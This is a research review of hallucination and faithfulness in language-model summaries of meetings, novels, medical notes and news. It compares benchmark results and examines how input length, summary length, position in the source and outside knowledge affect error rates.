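In a separate test, Belem and colleagues asked models about related subtopics that none of the documents discussed. The prompt told them to answer "No insights found" if there was nothing relevant. GPT-3.5-Turbo still wrote a summary in up to 79% of cases and GPT-4o in up to 44%. Llama 3.1 70B did best, declining 71% of the time on news. Models generally declined less often when given more documents, especially when the documents were conversations.

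A summary of an absent topic is always a wrong answer, and giving one is a serious fault in a tool for searching minutes. But its individual statements may still accurately report something else in the documents, so the 44% measures how often GPT-4o failed to decline, not how often it invented facts.

### General summaries of whole conversations

Zhou and colleagues' test, OmniCSEval, uses 1,800 conversations from six settings and only the instruction "Summarize the above conversation". They tested 28 models, most released in 2025. They used DeepSeek-V3.2 to split the summaries into atomic facts and check each fact against the conversation. The table shows the percentage of summary facts that were faithful, followed by completeness, for three of the models.

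| Setting | Average tokens | GPT-5 | GPT-4o | Qwen3-8B, no reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Daily chats | 215 | 93.1 / 81.8 | 93.9 / 74.1 | 90.2 / 66.6 |
| Customer service | 266 | 95.8 / 91.1 | 96.1 / 80.2 | 94.5 / 70.0 |
| Healthcare | 1,074 | 96.5 / 91.2 | 96.5 / 73.7 | 94.2 / 61.6 |
| Media interviews | 1,683 | 97.5 / 70.1 | 96.7 / 50.4 | 94.3 / 43.0 |
| Meetings | 10,261 | 98.2 / 80.7 | 97.6 / 36.5 | 94.9 / 34.7 |
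| Screenplays | 12,868 | 97.1 / 75.1 | 96.8 / 42.5 | 89.5 / 29.3 |

All three models were more faithful on long meetings than on short daily chats. But GPT-4o included only 36.5% of the key facts from meetings, and 19 of the 28 models, including every one that ran without reasoning, included less than half of them. For someone who missed a meeting, a missing key fact is a bigger risk than a false statement in most of these summaries.

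Part of the difference in faithfulness could come from the detector, DeepSeek-V3.2, if it misses more errors when the source is long. That would make the meeting summaries look more faithful than they are. Its balanced accuracy against human labels was 87%, the highest of the seven models that Zhou and colleagues tried. However, they checked only 20 summaries per setting, and the annotators could consult other language models on difficult cases, which may have raised the detector's agreement with the labels.

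GPT-5's observed error rates were 1.8% on meetings and 6.9% on daily chats. Missed errors alone are unlikely to reverse this order. Ignoring false alarms, the true rates would be equal only if the detector caught almost four times as large a share of the errors in chats as in meetings.

False alarms on daily chats are a more plausible problem, since people leave a lot unsaid in casual conversation. The detector found no support for about 15% of the facts in human-written summaries of these chats. Some of those summaries may be careless, but 15% is high for people summarising a couple of hundred words, so GPT-5's true error rate on chats may be lower than 6.9%.

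### Reasoning and model size

Five pairs of models in OmniCSEval show the effect of reasoning before writing. The figures are percentages averaged over the six settings.

| Pair | Faithfulness without reasoning | With reasoning | Completeness without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 and R1 | 96.2 | 95.7 | 60.1 | 71.7 |
| Qwen3-235B, Instruct and Thinking | 95.3 | 93.9 | 59.8 | 68.9 |
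| GLM-4.6, reasoning off and on | 95.5 | 95.5 | 57.3 | 61.7 |
| Qwen3-14B, reasoning off and on | 94.2 | 93.8 | 55.2 | 60.0 |
| Qwen3-8B, reasoning off and on | 92.9 | 92.6 | 50.9 | 56.8 |

Zhou and colleagues conclude that reasoning increases the risk of hallucination, but the effect is small in most pairs. The first two pairs compare separately released models, which may also differ in other parts of their training. Each of the last three pairs compares one model with and without reasoning, and faithfulness changed by at most 0.4 points. This agrees with the nearly identical rates for Claude 3.7 Sonnet on Vectara's leaderboard. Reasoning clearly improved completeness in all five pairs.

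Larger models were usually more faithful, though the gains shrank as models got larger. GPT-5 had an overall error rate of 3.6% per fact, compared with 4.2% for GPT-5-mini and 6.9% for the still smaller GPT-5-nano. GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini had nearly equal rates of 3.7% and 3.9%. Size made more difference on screenplays, which average 19 speakers. Qwen3-8B without reasoning had an error rate of 10.5% on screenplays, compared with 4.4% for the 235-billion-parameter Qwen3.

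### From facts to whole summaries

A faithfulness score above 95% sounds reassuring, but it applies to single facts. The 50,400 summaries in OmniCSEval contained about 1.1 million facts, or roughly 22 each. At GPT-5's overall error rate of 3.6% per fact, and if errors were independent, the share of 22-fact summaries with at least one error would be

1 − 0.964²² ≈ 0.55

or 55%. Errors tend to cluster, so the real share is probably lower.

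A summary with a lower error rate per fact can also be just as likely to contain an error if it states more facts. Suppose GPT-5 writes 10 facts about a daily chat and 40 about a meeting. At its error rates of 6.9% per fact for chats and 1.8% for meetings, about half of the summaries in each setting would contain an error.

The same calculation helps reconcile Zhou and colleagues' results with those of *DIAL-SUMMER*, where 70% of summaries were faulty. Those summaries averaged about four sentences. If each contained 15 facts, an error rate of about 8% per fact would make about 70% of them faulty. Qwen2.5-72B, a model about as large as the one Ramnath and colleagues used, had an error rate of 8.1% on daily chats in OmniCSEval. The summaries in the two studies may well be similar in quality.

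### Questions about whole novels

*Towards a Holistic and Automated Evaluation Framework for Multi-Level Comprehension of LLMs* (Deng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) tested models on much longer sources. Its benchmark, HAMLET, uses 16 novels averaging 101,000 tokens. The researchers divided each novel into 4,000-token passages and had GPT-4o write questions about each passage. A model then received the whole novel and answered each question with a short summary.

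Only 45% to 64% of the sentences were faithful, depending on the model and the kind of question. GPT-4o, the best of the six main models overall, scored 64% on questions about meaning and 61% on questions about the plot.

These scores may be too low, because the detector compared each sentence only with the passage the question was based on. A true statement based on another chapter could count as an error. Sentences that matched none of the passage's key facts scored especially low, averaging 27% for plot questions. Some of these were probably invented, but others may have been correct about a different part of the book.

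Deng and colleagues also compared Qwen2.5-32B with a version trained on DeepSeek-R1's output to reason. The reasoning version was 13 points more faithful but included fewer key facts, the reverse of the usual pattern in OmniCSEval. In both studies, no model that covered more of the source than its counterpart was also more faithful. The studies differ too much in training and length to tell whether reasoning generally helps or harms summaries of long sources.

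### Medical summaries

Medical studies report an even wider range of hallucination rates, from 1.47% to 61.6% according to *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM*, a reporting checklist for research on medical summaries. These rates are hard to interpret without knowing whether each study counted facts, sentences or whole summaries.

Williams, Bains and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries*, counted the summaries that contained errors. They had GPT-4 and GPT-3.5-Turbo summarise the notes from 100 emergency visits, and doctors checked the results. The notes had a median length of about 800 words. They instructed the models not to add information.

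| Share of summaries with at least one | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5-Turbo |
|---|---|---|
| Statement that the note contradicts | 10% | 36% |
| Statement with no basis in the note | 42% | 64% |
| Relevant omission | 47% | 50% |

The 42% corresponds to 48 separate unsupported statements. GPT-4's summaries had a median length of 235 words, which might be about 15 sentences. If so, 100 summaries would contain some 1,500 sentences, and a study that counted unsupported sentences could report a rate of only about 3% for the same summaries.

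The rate was also higher because the hospital had removed details that could identify patients from the notes, and in 15 cases GPT-4 filled in the missing text. Without these additions, the rate would have been between 27% and 42%, depending on how many of those summaries contained other unsupported statements. Most of the remaining additions were about follow-up care, such as appointments nobody had arranged or advice on when to return. Discharge summaries normally include such details, so GPT-4 may have added them to match the usual format.

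Most of the errors were minor. An emergency doctor rated their potential for harm at an average of 0.57 on a scale from 0 to 7. In the worst error, rated 6, GPT-4 filled a gap in the note with vertigo "likely due to a stroke", when the patient had a migraine. Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues (2025), in *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs*, also propose both classifying errors and evaluating the harm they could do. Such assessments are rare. Only one of the 30 studies in a review cited by *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM* analysed the risk to patients.

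A recent headline shows how easily readers can mistake the unit of an error rate. Yesil Science's *Hospital AI Tool Hallucinates Twelve Percent of Time* (2026) describes a medRxiv preprint by Bodanki, Capone and colleagues, who evaluated Epic IP Insights, a tool that summarises patients' records, in a system of seven hospitals. An automatic detector flagged 11.79% of the 40,452 atomic facts in 671 summaries.

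That works out at about 60 facts per summary, of which about seven are flagged. If the detector is roughly right, nearly every summary contains an error, though the headline could suggest that seven out of eight have none. Yesil Science calls the flagged facts "fabricated", but a flag can also mark a distorted fact or a false alarm. In a check of five summaries, the detector disagreed with doctors on 9 of 295 facts. At a similar rate of disagreement across the full set, the share of wrong facts would be near 9% if all the disagreements were false alarms and near 15% if all were missed errors, but the sample is too small to establish the true figure.

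The tool also used only 5.8% of a patient's available notes on average, so a summary could be faithful to the notes it used and still leave out most of the patient's history.

### Why the results conflict

Newer models can't explain most of the disagreement, because several of these studies tested GPT-4o. The transcript supported 97.6% of the facts in its general summaries of meetings, but only 61% to 64% of its sentences were faithful when it answered questions about novels. Part of this gap arises because the first figure counts facts and the second counts sentences. If each sentence contained three facts and errors were independent, a sentence-level score of 63% would still mean that about 14% of the facts were wrong, compared with 2.4% on meetings.

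The request probably accounts for much of the rest. A model asked only to summarise a meeting can choose topics that the speakers discussed at length. If a user asks about the office lease, the model has to cover that topic, even though the transcript may contain only a tentative suggestion and a postponement. Deng and colleagues' questions have a similar effect because each concerns one short passage in a novel.

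A general summary can also avoid errors by leaving out the difficult topics. Suppose a meeting has three main topics and one marginal topic, and a model has the average error rates that Tang and colleagues found for council meetings. If the summary gave all four topics equal space, about 18% of its sentences would contain errors. Dropping the marginal topic would lower the rate to 14%, but the reader would learn less. Such omissions may partly explain GPT-4o's high faithfulness, since its completeness on meetings was low. They don't explain GPT-5's results, since GPT-5 had the highest completeness on meetings of all 28 models and was also the most faithful.

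The effect of length is harder to isolate. Vectara found that error rates tended to rise with article length, but in OmniCSEval the long meetings had lower rates than the short chats. Meetings and chats differ in far more than length, though. Meetings and screenplays are closer in length, yet Qwen3-8B without reasoning made twice as many errors per fact on screenplays as on meetings, so the kind of conversation can matter a great deal even when length changes little.

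Belem and colleagues came closer to testing length alone, because they added more documents of the same kind. Going from two documents to ten changed the hallucination rate by no more than about 5 percentage points for most models, though it rose by up to 10 points for Gemini 1.5 Flash. However, larger sets can contain more facts about the subtopic, which makes a bullet point more likely to match one of them. This could have hidden an increase in errors. A better test would lengthen the source without changing the request or the facts needed to answer it.

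## Why long inputs can raise the error rate

Long transcripts usually get longer summaries and often involve more speakers and topics. If a model makes more errors on them, the cause could be the length of the transcript, the length of the summary or the content. Several experiments change one of these while keeping the others roughly constant.

### Text that older models never read

BART, PEGASUS and similar models from around 2020 could read only the first 1,024 tokens of a source. Such a model would have to summarise a typical OmniCSEval meeting from its first tenth. *An Empirical Survey on Long Document Summarization* (Koh, Ju and colleagues, 2022) examined five collections of long documents. In four of them, this limit cut off at least half of the average document.

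The missing text mattered because long documents don't put all their main points first. In *How Far are We from Robust Long Abstractive Summarization?* (2022), Koh, Ju and colleagues traced the sentences of human-written summaries of scientific papers and US government reports back to the source passages they came from. The first 1,000 tokens of the source held only about 20% of the key content, the first 4,000 about 60%, and the first 8,000 about 80%.

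The researchers then extended both models to read 4,000 or 8,000 tokens and had three annotators judge the summaries. Each additional 1,000 tokens raised summaries' coverage of the main ideas by 0.3 to 3.0 percentage points. The share of consistent sentences rose by 0.7 to 2.0 points, but only the largest of these gains, for BART on scientific papers, was statistically significant. Truncation therefore made summaries less complete, but the evidence that it also caused errors is weaker.

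Truncation could have caused errors in several ways, one of which is through training. A reference summary covers the whole paper, so a model that is given only the beginning learns to make statements that its input doesn't support, much as models trained on XSum did. Current models can accept 100,000 tokens or more, which is enough for almost any single meeting. Truncation now matters mainly when the record is much longer than that, or when software passes only part of it to the model.

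### Position in the source

A model can receive the whole source and still use some parts less reliably than others. Earlier research on question answering found that language models often fail to use information in the middle of a long input. Wan and colleagues tested whether summaries are also less faithful to the middle of the source.

The researchers used six collections of documents, treating each section of a scientific paper as a separate document. They used MiniCheck to score every summary sentence against each document, then assigned the sentence to the document where it scored highest and kept only that score. This prevented a summary from appearing unfaithful to a document just because few of its sentences were about that document. In four of the six collections, most models were less faithful to the middle documents than to the first or last.

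But the middle sections of a scientific paper may be harder to summarise. To rule this out, Wan and colleagues reordered the documents, placing those most similar to the human-written reference summary first, in the middle or last, and had GPT-4o summarise them again. The table shows the faithfulness scores in per cent.

| Collection | Average words | Original order | Key documents first | In the middle | Last |
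|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiXScience (research abstracts) | 805 | 70.1 | 67.6 | 62.1 | 68.2 |
| PubMed (medical papers) | 2,850 | 91.3 | 92.6 | 93.4 | 92.2 |
| MultiNews (sets of news articles) | 4,926 | 92.2 | 90.0 | 89.0 | 90.6 |
| ArXiv (scientific papers) | 5,826 | 91.3 | 91.5 | 92.2 | 91.7 |
| SummHay (sets of 100 documents) | 87,913 | 73.5 | 62.7 | 66.5 | 84.6 |

Only the document order changes within each row, so the large differences for MultiXScience and SummHay are good evidence that position can affect faithfulness. MiniCheck processed each document separately, so the order could not affect its scoring. Placing the key documents in the middle gave the lowest score in two collections and the highest in two others, where the differences were small. In SummHay, GPT-4o scored 21.9 points higher with the key documents last than with them first.

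The effect also occurs with short sources. Placing the key documents in the middle did the most harm in MultiXScience, whose sources average about 800 words. In SummHay, which has by far the longest sources, results were worse for the start than for the middle. Wan and colleagues suggest that models focus on the beginning of short inputs and shift towards the end as inputs get longer.

They tested this by starting with one document and adding the others one at a time, having the models write a new summary at each step. On the two collections of scientific papers, faithfulness first fell and then recovered. It declined on the short abstracts and rose for most models on news. The prompts asked for a fixed number of sentences, so longer summaries can't explain the changes. The scoring method may explain part of the recovery, because each added document makes an unsupported sentence more likely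 to match something in the input.

Wan and colleagues also tried to correct the bias in GPT-4o. Telling it to pay special attention to the first, middle or last documents helped somewhat, but not always for the documents named in the prompt. On the medical papers, telling it to focus on the first documents gave the best result for the middle ones. More elaborate methods scored lower than the ordinary prompt on every collection. One summarised each document separately and merged the results, and another updated a single summary as it read each new document. The updating method had a position bias of its own, tending either to keep its existing summary or to concentrate on the newest document.

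### Changing the input and output separately

*Hallucinate at the Last in Long Response Generation* comes close to testing input length alone. Yang and colleagues gave four models Wikipedia articles of 1,000 to 8,000 tokens. They asked for a short summary of 100 to 200 words and a long one of up to about 30% of the article's length. A language model split the summaries into atomic facts, and the open version of HHEM scored how well the source supported each fact.

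The table shows averages of the study's scores on a scale from 0 to 100. Comparing the first two columns shows the effect of a longer source when the requested summary stays short, and comparing the last two shows the effect of a longer summary of the same sources.

| Model | Short summary, source of 1,000–4,000 tokens | Short summary, source of 5,000–8,000 tokens | Long summary, source of 5,000–8,000 tokens |
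|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 76.0 | 76.5 | 73.8 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 76.2 | 78.5 | 76.7 |
| GPT-4o mini | 73.9 | 77.0 | 68.6 |
| Mistral 7B | 76.7 | 82.5 | 84.3 |

In this range, output length affected faithfulness more than input length did. None of the models became less faithful when the source was longer. Writing a longer summary lowered GPT-4o mini's score by 8.4 points and Llama's and Qwen's by about 2 to 3 points, but slightly raised Mistral's.

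A second measurement also showed no effect of source length. GPT-4 checked Llama's long summaries sentence by sentence, using the FineSurE method, and judged 83.3% of sentences faithful for 1,000-token sources and 86.8% for 8,000-token ones. For source lengths in between, the figure ranged from 78.9% to 86.7%, with no trend.

Two features of the method could hide a modest effect of input length. HHEM compared each fact with separate pieces of the source and kept the highest score, so a longer source offered more chances of a false match. The researchers also discarded summaries in which a model repeated sentences or whole paragraphs, and this repetition was more common with longer sources.

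### The end of a summary

Yang and colleagues measured how much faithfulness drops near the end of summaries by dividing each summary into five equal parts and comparing the last part's score with the average of the first four. The table shows how many points lower the last part scored, averaged over all eight source lengths.

| Model | Short summaries | Long summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 6.6 | 8.3 |
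| Qwen2.5 7B | 5.3 | 7.2 |
| GPT-4o mini | 9.7 | 8.4 |
| Mistral 7B | 4.8 | 0.7 |

The study concludes that the decline is worse in long summaries. These averages support this conclusion for Llama and Qwen, but not for GPT-4o mini or Mistral. Llama's long summaries also became less faithful at the end when the sources were scientific papers, medical papers or government reports, so the pattern isn't limited to Wikipedia.

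One proposed cause is that models pay more attention to their own text as a summary gets longer. When a model chooses the next token, it gives each earlier token a weight that determines how much that token influences the choice. Nearly all the earlier tokens belong to the source at the start of a summary, but by the end hundreds belong to the summary. Yang and colleagues found that most of the models shifted their attention towards their own text as they wrote. The weights measured for Llama were nearly four times as high for the last sentence as for the first or middle one. Mistral's were similar for all three, which fits its steady faithfulness in long summaries.

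This is only a correlation across a few models. Minor points may also tend to come last in summaries, and earlier evidence shows that models make more errors on topics the source barely covers. A stronger test would direct a model's attention back to the source and check whether the final sentences improved.

The researchers compared four possible remedies, using Llama and articles of 7,000 tokens:

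- BooookScore's method splits the source into chunks of 2,048 tokens, summarises each and merges the summaries.
- MInference computes only part of the attention between tokens, mainly to save time.
- LongWriter is a version of Llama trained to write long texts.
- AdaCAD adjusts the word probabilities to favour the source when it conflicts with what the model learned in training.

| Method | First four fifths | Last fifth | Whole summary |
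|---|---|---|---|
| Llama alone | 74 | 64 | 72 |
| BooookScore | 77 | 75 | 77 |
| MInference | 76 | 69 | 75 |
| LongWriter | 77 | 70 | 75 |
| AdaCAD | 80 | 64 | 77 |

Splitting and merging nearly removed the drop at the end. AdaCAD did not improve the last fifth, but it improved the rest enough to give the same overall score. Judging the methods only by the size of the drop would therefore make AdaCAD look worse than Llama alone. LongWriter's result is hard to compare because its summaries averaged about 3,300 words, four times as long as Llama's.

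Merging helped here but lowered GPT-4o's scores in the tests by Wan and colleagues. Those tests asked for only five to ten sentences on most collections, whereas Llama wrote more than 800 words. Splitting may help most with long outputs, because each partial summary stays short. When the output is only a few sentences, merging adds another rewrite, which can introduce errors. This explanation is tentative because the studies also used different models and scoring methods.

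### Longer summaries contain more facts

A longer summary has more chances to contain an error. In annotations by Koh and colleagues, on average, 35% of the models' summaries of scientific papers contained an error, compared with 81% of their summaries of government reports. Wan and colleagues reused most of these summaries and give average lengths of 6.4 sentences for the paper summaries and 14.5 for the report summaries.

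If the two groups had the same error rate per sentence and errors were independent, about 62% of the report summaries would contain an error. Summary length alone could explain more than half of the gap. Content probably explains some of the rest, since the scientific papers had gone through a cleaning step that made them easier to summarise.

Limiting a summary's length does not always make it more faithful. *A Red Teaming Framework for Large Language Models* (2026) compared models with and without a length limit. The limit reduced the rate of unfaithfulness from 9.0% to 5.6% for a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, but the rate for Jais-70B, a model built for Arabic, rose from 15.7% to 18.2%. A tight limit may force a model to compress several statements into one sentence, where it can combine them wrongly.

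Models also don't automatically write more when the source is longer. *Parallel Context Compaction for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Serving* (2026), which studies how AI agents condense their own long histories, argues that models learn a typical summary length in training and stay near it however long the input is. This fits Yang and colleagues' figures: they asked for 1,400 to 1,750 words on 7,000-token articles, but the four models averaged only 751 to 925. When a transcript grows and its summary doesn't, the model has to leave more out, so omissions are a more likely result than errors.

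### Inputs of 100,000 tokens and more

A few thousand tokens is now a short input, and models may behave differently at much greater lengths. Roig (2026), in *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?*, tested this with question answering, a different task from summarisation. A program filled a database with invented facts and used templates to turn them into documents. Some questions were about people or things that appeared nowhere in the documents, or details that a particular document left out. Any specific answer to such a question was a fabrication, so Roig could score the answers without using a language model as a judge.

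All 35 models had openly available weights, and 11 could be tested at all three lengths. The table shows the fabrication rate in per cent for seven of the 11, each at its best setting.

| Model | 32,000 tokens | 128,000 | 200,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 Next 80B | 7.0 | 8.0 | 10.3 |
| Qwen3 Coder 480B | 12.2 | 16.9 | 27.5 |
| Qwen3 235B | 19.8 | 22.1 | 33.2 |
| Qwen3 4B | 25.3 | 29.8 | 26.0 |
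| Llama 4 Maverick | 28.1 | 38.8 | 43.3 |
| GLM 4.7 | 16.3 | 10.4 | 46.7 |
| GLM 4.6 | 7.0 | 13.8 | 69.5 |

All 11 models fabricated more at 200,000 tokens than at 32,000, with a median increase of about 10 percentage points. Qwen3 Next barely changed, while GLM 4.6 went from one of the most reliable models to the least reliable. Between 32,000 and 128,000 tokens, the rate rose for 19 of 26 models and fell for seven. A model's performance on a moderately long input is therefore a poor guide to its performance on a very long one.

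The answers are short whatever the input length, so longer outputs are unlikely to explain the increase. But adding documents adds names and details similar to those in the question, so the test increases the amount of potentially confusing content along with the length. The rates also measure how often models answer questions that have no answer, and general summarisation doesn't involve such questions.

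*LongNovel* found another kind of failure in models that check summaries. When the text reached 64,000 tokens, Llama 3.1 8B no longer gave any valid verdicts, and instead repeated itself or wrote a new summary. Evidently, a small model can stop following its instructions when the input is long, even if the input fits within its advertised context window.

### Linking distant statements

Suppose that 40 minutes after the invented discussion, Ruth says, "Let's hold off on the flights until the venue confirms." A summary that still says Karim will book them by Friday is now wrong, although the earlier turns fully support it. A correct summary requires the model to treat the later remark as cancelling the earlier agreement. A detector that accepts a statement if any one chunk supports it would miss the error. In longer meetings, people have more chances to revise a decision, and the revision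 can come further from the original remark.

Roig's results suggest that longer inputs reduce a model's ability to combine information more than its ability to find it. When the input grew from 32,000 to 200,000 tokens, Qwen3 Coder 480B's accuracy fell from 93% to 82% on questions about a single document, and from 93% to 61% on questions that required several documents. Part of the steeper fall may be because a larger collection contains more items to find, count and compare.

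Koh and colleagues' experiments with extracts show why connecting text matters. For some models, the researchers kept only the source sentences that best matched the reference summary. The resulting summaries often covered more of the main ideas but were less consistent, and they contained more errors in how statements were linked. The extract no longer showed how the selected sentences related to each other. Extracting only the turns judged important from a meeting could have the same effect by removing the question that a "yes" answers.

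In *Discourse-Driven Evaluation*, Zhong and Litman (2025) examined the structure of the faulty sentences. They used 3,138 annotated summary sentences from the same collections of scientific papers and government reports. A parser divided each summary into short, clause-like units and arranged them in a tree showing how they relate, for example by contrast or elaboration. The table gives the percentage of sentences with each structure.

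| Error in the sentence | One unit | Several units | Split between two branches of the tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 23 | 69 | 8 |
| Coreference | 0 | 89 | 11 |
| Circumstance | 8 | 84 | 8 |
| Entity | 10 | 79 | 11 |
| Out of article | 13 | 72 | 15 |
| Predicate | 13 | 67 | 20 |
| Discourse link | 23 | 63 | 14 |

Sentences with coreference, circumstance or entity errors were complex more often than correct sentences were. These are the kinds of error that would attribute a statement to the wrong person or present a proposal as a decision. A complex sentence also makes more claims, so it has more chances to be wrong, and the table doesn't adjust for this.

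Linking errors did not follow the pattern, perhaps because they often concern the relation between two sentences. Zhong and Litman also found that faulty sentences tended to be less central to the summary's structure.

Their findings also helped with detection. Dividing the source along its discourse structure, instead of into chunks of fixed length, raised the AUC of a detector based on MiniCheck from 78.7% to 85.2% on scientific papers and from 83.2% to 87.5% on government reports. On sets of separate news articles, the AUC fell from 57.7% to 44.8%, so the benefit depends on the source having a structure that the parser can follow. The study used written documents and summaries from older models. Interruptions and unfinished sentences would probably make a meeting transcript harder to parse.

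### Speech-recognition errors

A meeting transcript often comes from speech-recognition software, which can make errors before the summariser starts. If the software transcribes Ruth's "forty places" as "fourteen places", a summary that says fourteen is faithful to the transcript but wrong about the meeting. The same happens if the software attributes Joan's warning about the fares to Ruth. A detector or annotator with only the transcript would miss both errors. Finding them requires the recording or someone who attended the meeting.

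Speech recognition errors can also make a summary inconsistent with the transcript, because a model may guess wrongly when it tries to repair a garbled passage. GPT-4 similarly filled the gaps in the emergency notes that Williams and colleagues studied.

A longer recording produces more speech recognition errors in total, but not necessarily more per statement. If the software gets one word in 20 wrong, an 8,000-word transcript will contain about 400 wrong words and a 16,000-word transcript about 800. If the sound quality is the same, a ten-fact summary of the longer transcript is no more likely to repeat a wrong word. Background noise, overlapping speech and unfamiliar names are therefore better warning signs of these errors than the length of the meeting.

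### Length and content in the conflicting results

Vectara's error rates tended to rise with article length, while OmniCSEval's models were often more accurate on long meetings than on short chats. Output length helps explain the difference. Vectara counts faulty summaries, and a longer summary is more likely to contain an error, whereas OmniCSEval counts individual wrong facts. The experiments with Wikipedia articles suggest that source length itself makes little difference up to 8,000 tokens, although GPT-4o mini's facts became less reliable when it wrote more.

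Content also affects the error rate, which was higher for Qwen3-8B on screenplays than on meetings. For a typical meeting of about 10,000 tokens, the number of facts in the summary and the difficulty of the discussion are therefore more likely to cause errors than the length of the transcript. Length becomes a more serious concern above 100,000 tokens, though the evidence there comes mainly from question answering and the results differ greatly between models.

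## Whether knowledge from outside the source helps

A model needs prior knowledge to summarise at all. If Karim had said in the invented meeting that he would fly from Heathrow, the model could reasonably write that he was leaving from London, though nobody named the city. But prior knowledge also causes errors. It leads the model to add details missing from the source, especially on marginal topics, and can override information in the source. Some researchers therefore give the model more outside knowledge so that its additions are at least true, while others try to weaken the influence of its prior knowledge.

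### How many additions are true

Cao, Dong and Cheung (2021), in *Hallucinated but Factual! Inspecting the Factuality of Hallucinations in Abstractive Summarization*, examined 800 BART summaries of XSum articles. They extracted 2,838 entities (names, places, dates and numbers) and looked up the ones that the source article didn't support.

| Entity in the summary | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Supported by the article | 1,921 | 67.7% |
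| Unsupported but true | 441 | 15.5% |
| Unsupported and false, or impossible to confirm | 421 | 14.8% |
| Misrepresents the article | 55 | 1.9% |

Cao and colleagues found that about half of the additions were true. For example, one article mentioned only "Mr Juncker", and BART wrote "European Commission President Jean-Claude Juncker". Maynez and colleagues had found that only about one in ten of a pretrained model's unfaithful summaries were true. The results differ partly because a summary is true only if everything in it is, whereas Cao and colleagues counted single entities.

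They then tried to separate true additions from false ones automatically. If e is the entity, c the rest of the summary and S the source, they computed two probabilities with language models:

- the prior probability, P(e | c), which ignores the source
- the posterior probability, P(e | c, S), which takes it into account

False additions tend to have low values for both probabilities, while true additions usually have a high posterior probability. For example, an article about Mr Juncker and European asylum quotas makes "Jean-Claude" likely even though the name never appears in it. The method classifies a new entity by finding the 20 labelled entities with the most similar probabilities, and it also considers whether the entity's words appear in the source.

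This method classified entities as true or false with 91% accuracy, compared with 81% for a rule that treats everything missing from the source as false. But about 85% of the entities were true, so accepting all of them would have been about 85% accurate. When the method had to sort entities into supported by the source, true additions and false additions, it found only 56% of the false additions. Of the entities it labelled as true additions, 39% were actually supported or false, so it is too unreliable for deciding which additions to keep.

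Cao and colleagues also investigated where BART had learned the true additions. Many were probable under a model trained on XSum but improbable under one trained on CNN/DailyMail, so BART had apparently learned them from other BBC articles in its training set. Such knowledge goes out of date. For example, a model that has learned who leads the European Commission may keep writing that name after someone else takes office.

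### Facts from a knowledge base

A knowledge base stores facts as links between entities, such as the link between the village of Wimblington and its county, Cambridgeshire. In *Faithful to the Document or to the World?*, Dong, Wieting and Verga (2022) tested whether Wikidata, a large public knowledge base, could account for what human-written summaries add to the article. In XSum, 59.9% of the places named in the reference summaries were missing from the article. Following one link from an entity in the article reached 31.6% of these missing places. Following two or three links reached hardly any more, although two links raised the average number of facts per article from 790 to 5,365.

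The researchers first added linked facts about places to the end of the article. This raised an automatic consistency score from 23.7 to 24.2, but random facts raised it to 24.1, so the relevance of the facts made almost no difference.

Their second method revises a finished summary:

1. A summarisation model writes a draft.
2. A program blanks out the entities in the draft.
3. A second model, which can look up Wikidata facts, fills in the blanks.

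In one case, the draft said a fire at a plastics firm in Wimblington was in Oxfordshire, and the revision correctly changed the county to Cambridgeshire. The table shows the percentage of entities in XSum summaries that matched the reference summary, before and after revision.

| Type of entity | Not in the source: before | After | In the source: before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Place | 68.7 | 73.4 | 64.3 | 65.3 |
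| Person | 80.0 | 76.1 | 79.8 | 72.6 |
| Organisation | 66.8 | 50.1 | 74.0 | 55.5 |

The revision improved only the names of places. Wikidata covers places better than people and organisations, and facts about places rarely change. For people and organisations, the revision often replaced a name that had matched the reference. Some of the replacements may have been acceptable, because the measure marks "New York City" as wrong if the reference has "Manhattan".

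Human judges who compared entities before and after revision preferred the revised entity in 26.7% of 288 judgements and the original in 22.3%. They rated most of the rest equally good or equally bad. Dong and colleagues call this difference significant, but in a sample this size, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about a quarter of the time.

*Reducing Hallucinations in Entity Abstract Summarization with Facts-Template Decomposition* (2024) applies a similar idea to summaries that describe a single entity, as the opening of an encyclopaedia article does. Its system writes a template with blanks, fills them from the input documents and then corrects the entries using an outside source of facts. The corrections reduced hallucinations, but without them the system performed only about as well as existing models. This approach suits subjects that a knowledge base covers, but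 not private details such as who agreed to book a flight.

### Whether a true addition is an error

Cao and colleagues argue that researchers shouldn't treat all information added from outside the source alike, because some of it gives readers background they need. For example, someone who doesn't follow European politics will understand an article that mentions Mr Juncker better if the summary says who he is. Dong and colleagues add that human writers routinely include such background, so a model that never did would not summarise the way people do.

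Many evaluations nevertheless count every addition as an error. *Averaging Bias* (2026), for example, prompts a language-model judge to reject any sentence that adds information missing from the source, and to reject it when in doubt. The best argument for this rule is that readers can't tell true additions from false ones without looking them up. Readers who trusted an entity added by BART would have been wrong about half the time. They would probably be wrong less often with newer models, since most of DeepSeek-R1's faulty summaries in Vectara's review had only benign errors.

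Information added to a summary can also be true today but false for the time the source describes. Dong and colleagues point out that Wikidata listed Joe Biden as US president, although he didn't hold the office when the articles in their datasets appeared.

Background is more useful in a news digest than in meeting minutes. A summariser could keep it separate from the source's content by putting it in a marked note with a link. Ding and colleagues similarly required their annotators to cite a reliable web page for every sentence they classed as true but dependent on outside knowledge.

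Their definitions assume that the source and outside knowledge never contradict each other. When the two conflict, a summary should follow the source, and several methods try to make models do so by changing how the model chooses each word.

### Favouring words that depend on the source

A word may be probable because the source supports it or because it is common in similar texts. To separate these influences, one can compare the word's probability with and without the source. If x is the source, y the next word and c the summary so far, their pointwise mutual information is

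log P(y | c, x) − log P(y | c)

A word's pointwise mutual information with the source is its log-probability given the source minus its log-probability without the source. The score is high when the source makes the word much more likely. Van der Poel, Cotterell and Meister (2022), in *Mutual Information Alleviates Hallucinations in Abstractive Summarization*, found that using this score for every word made summaries less similar to the references. They therefore subtracted only a fraction of the second term, and only when the model was uncertain about the next word. Uncertainty was a reasonable trigger because the models' average entropy was higher at the first word of an unsupported passage than at supported words (4.20 against 3.69 for one model, and 3.11 against 2.39 for the other).

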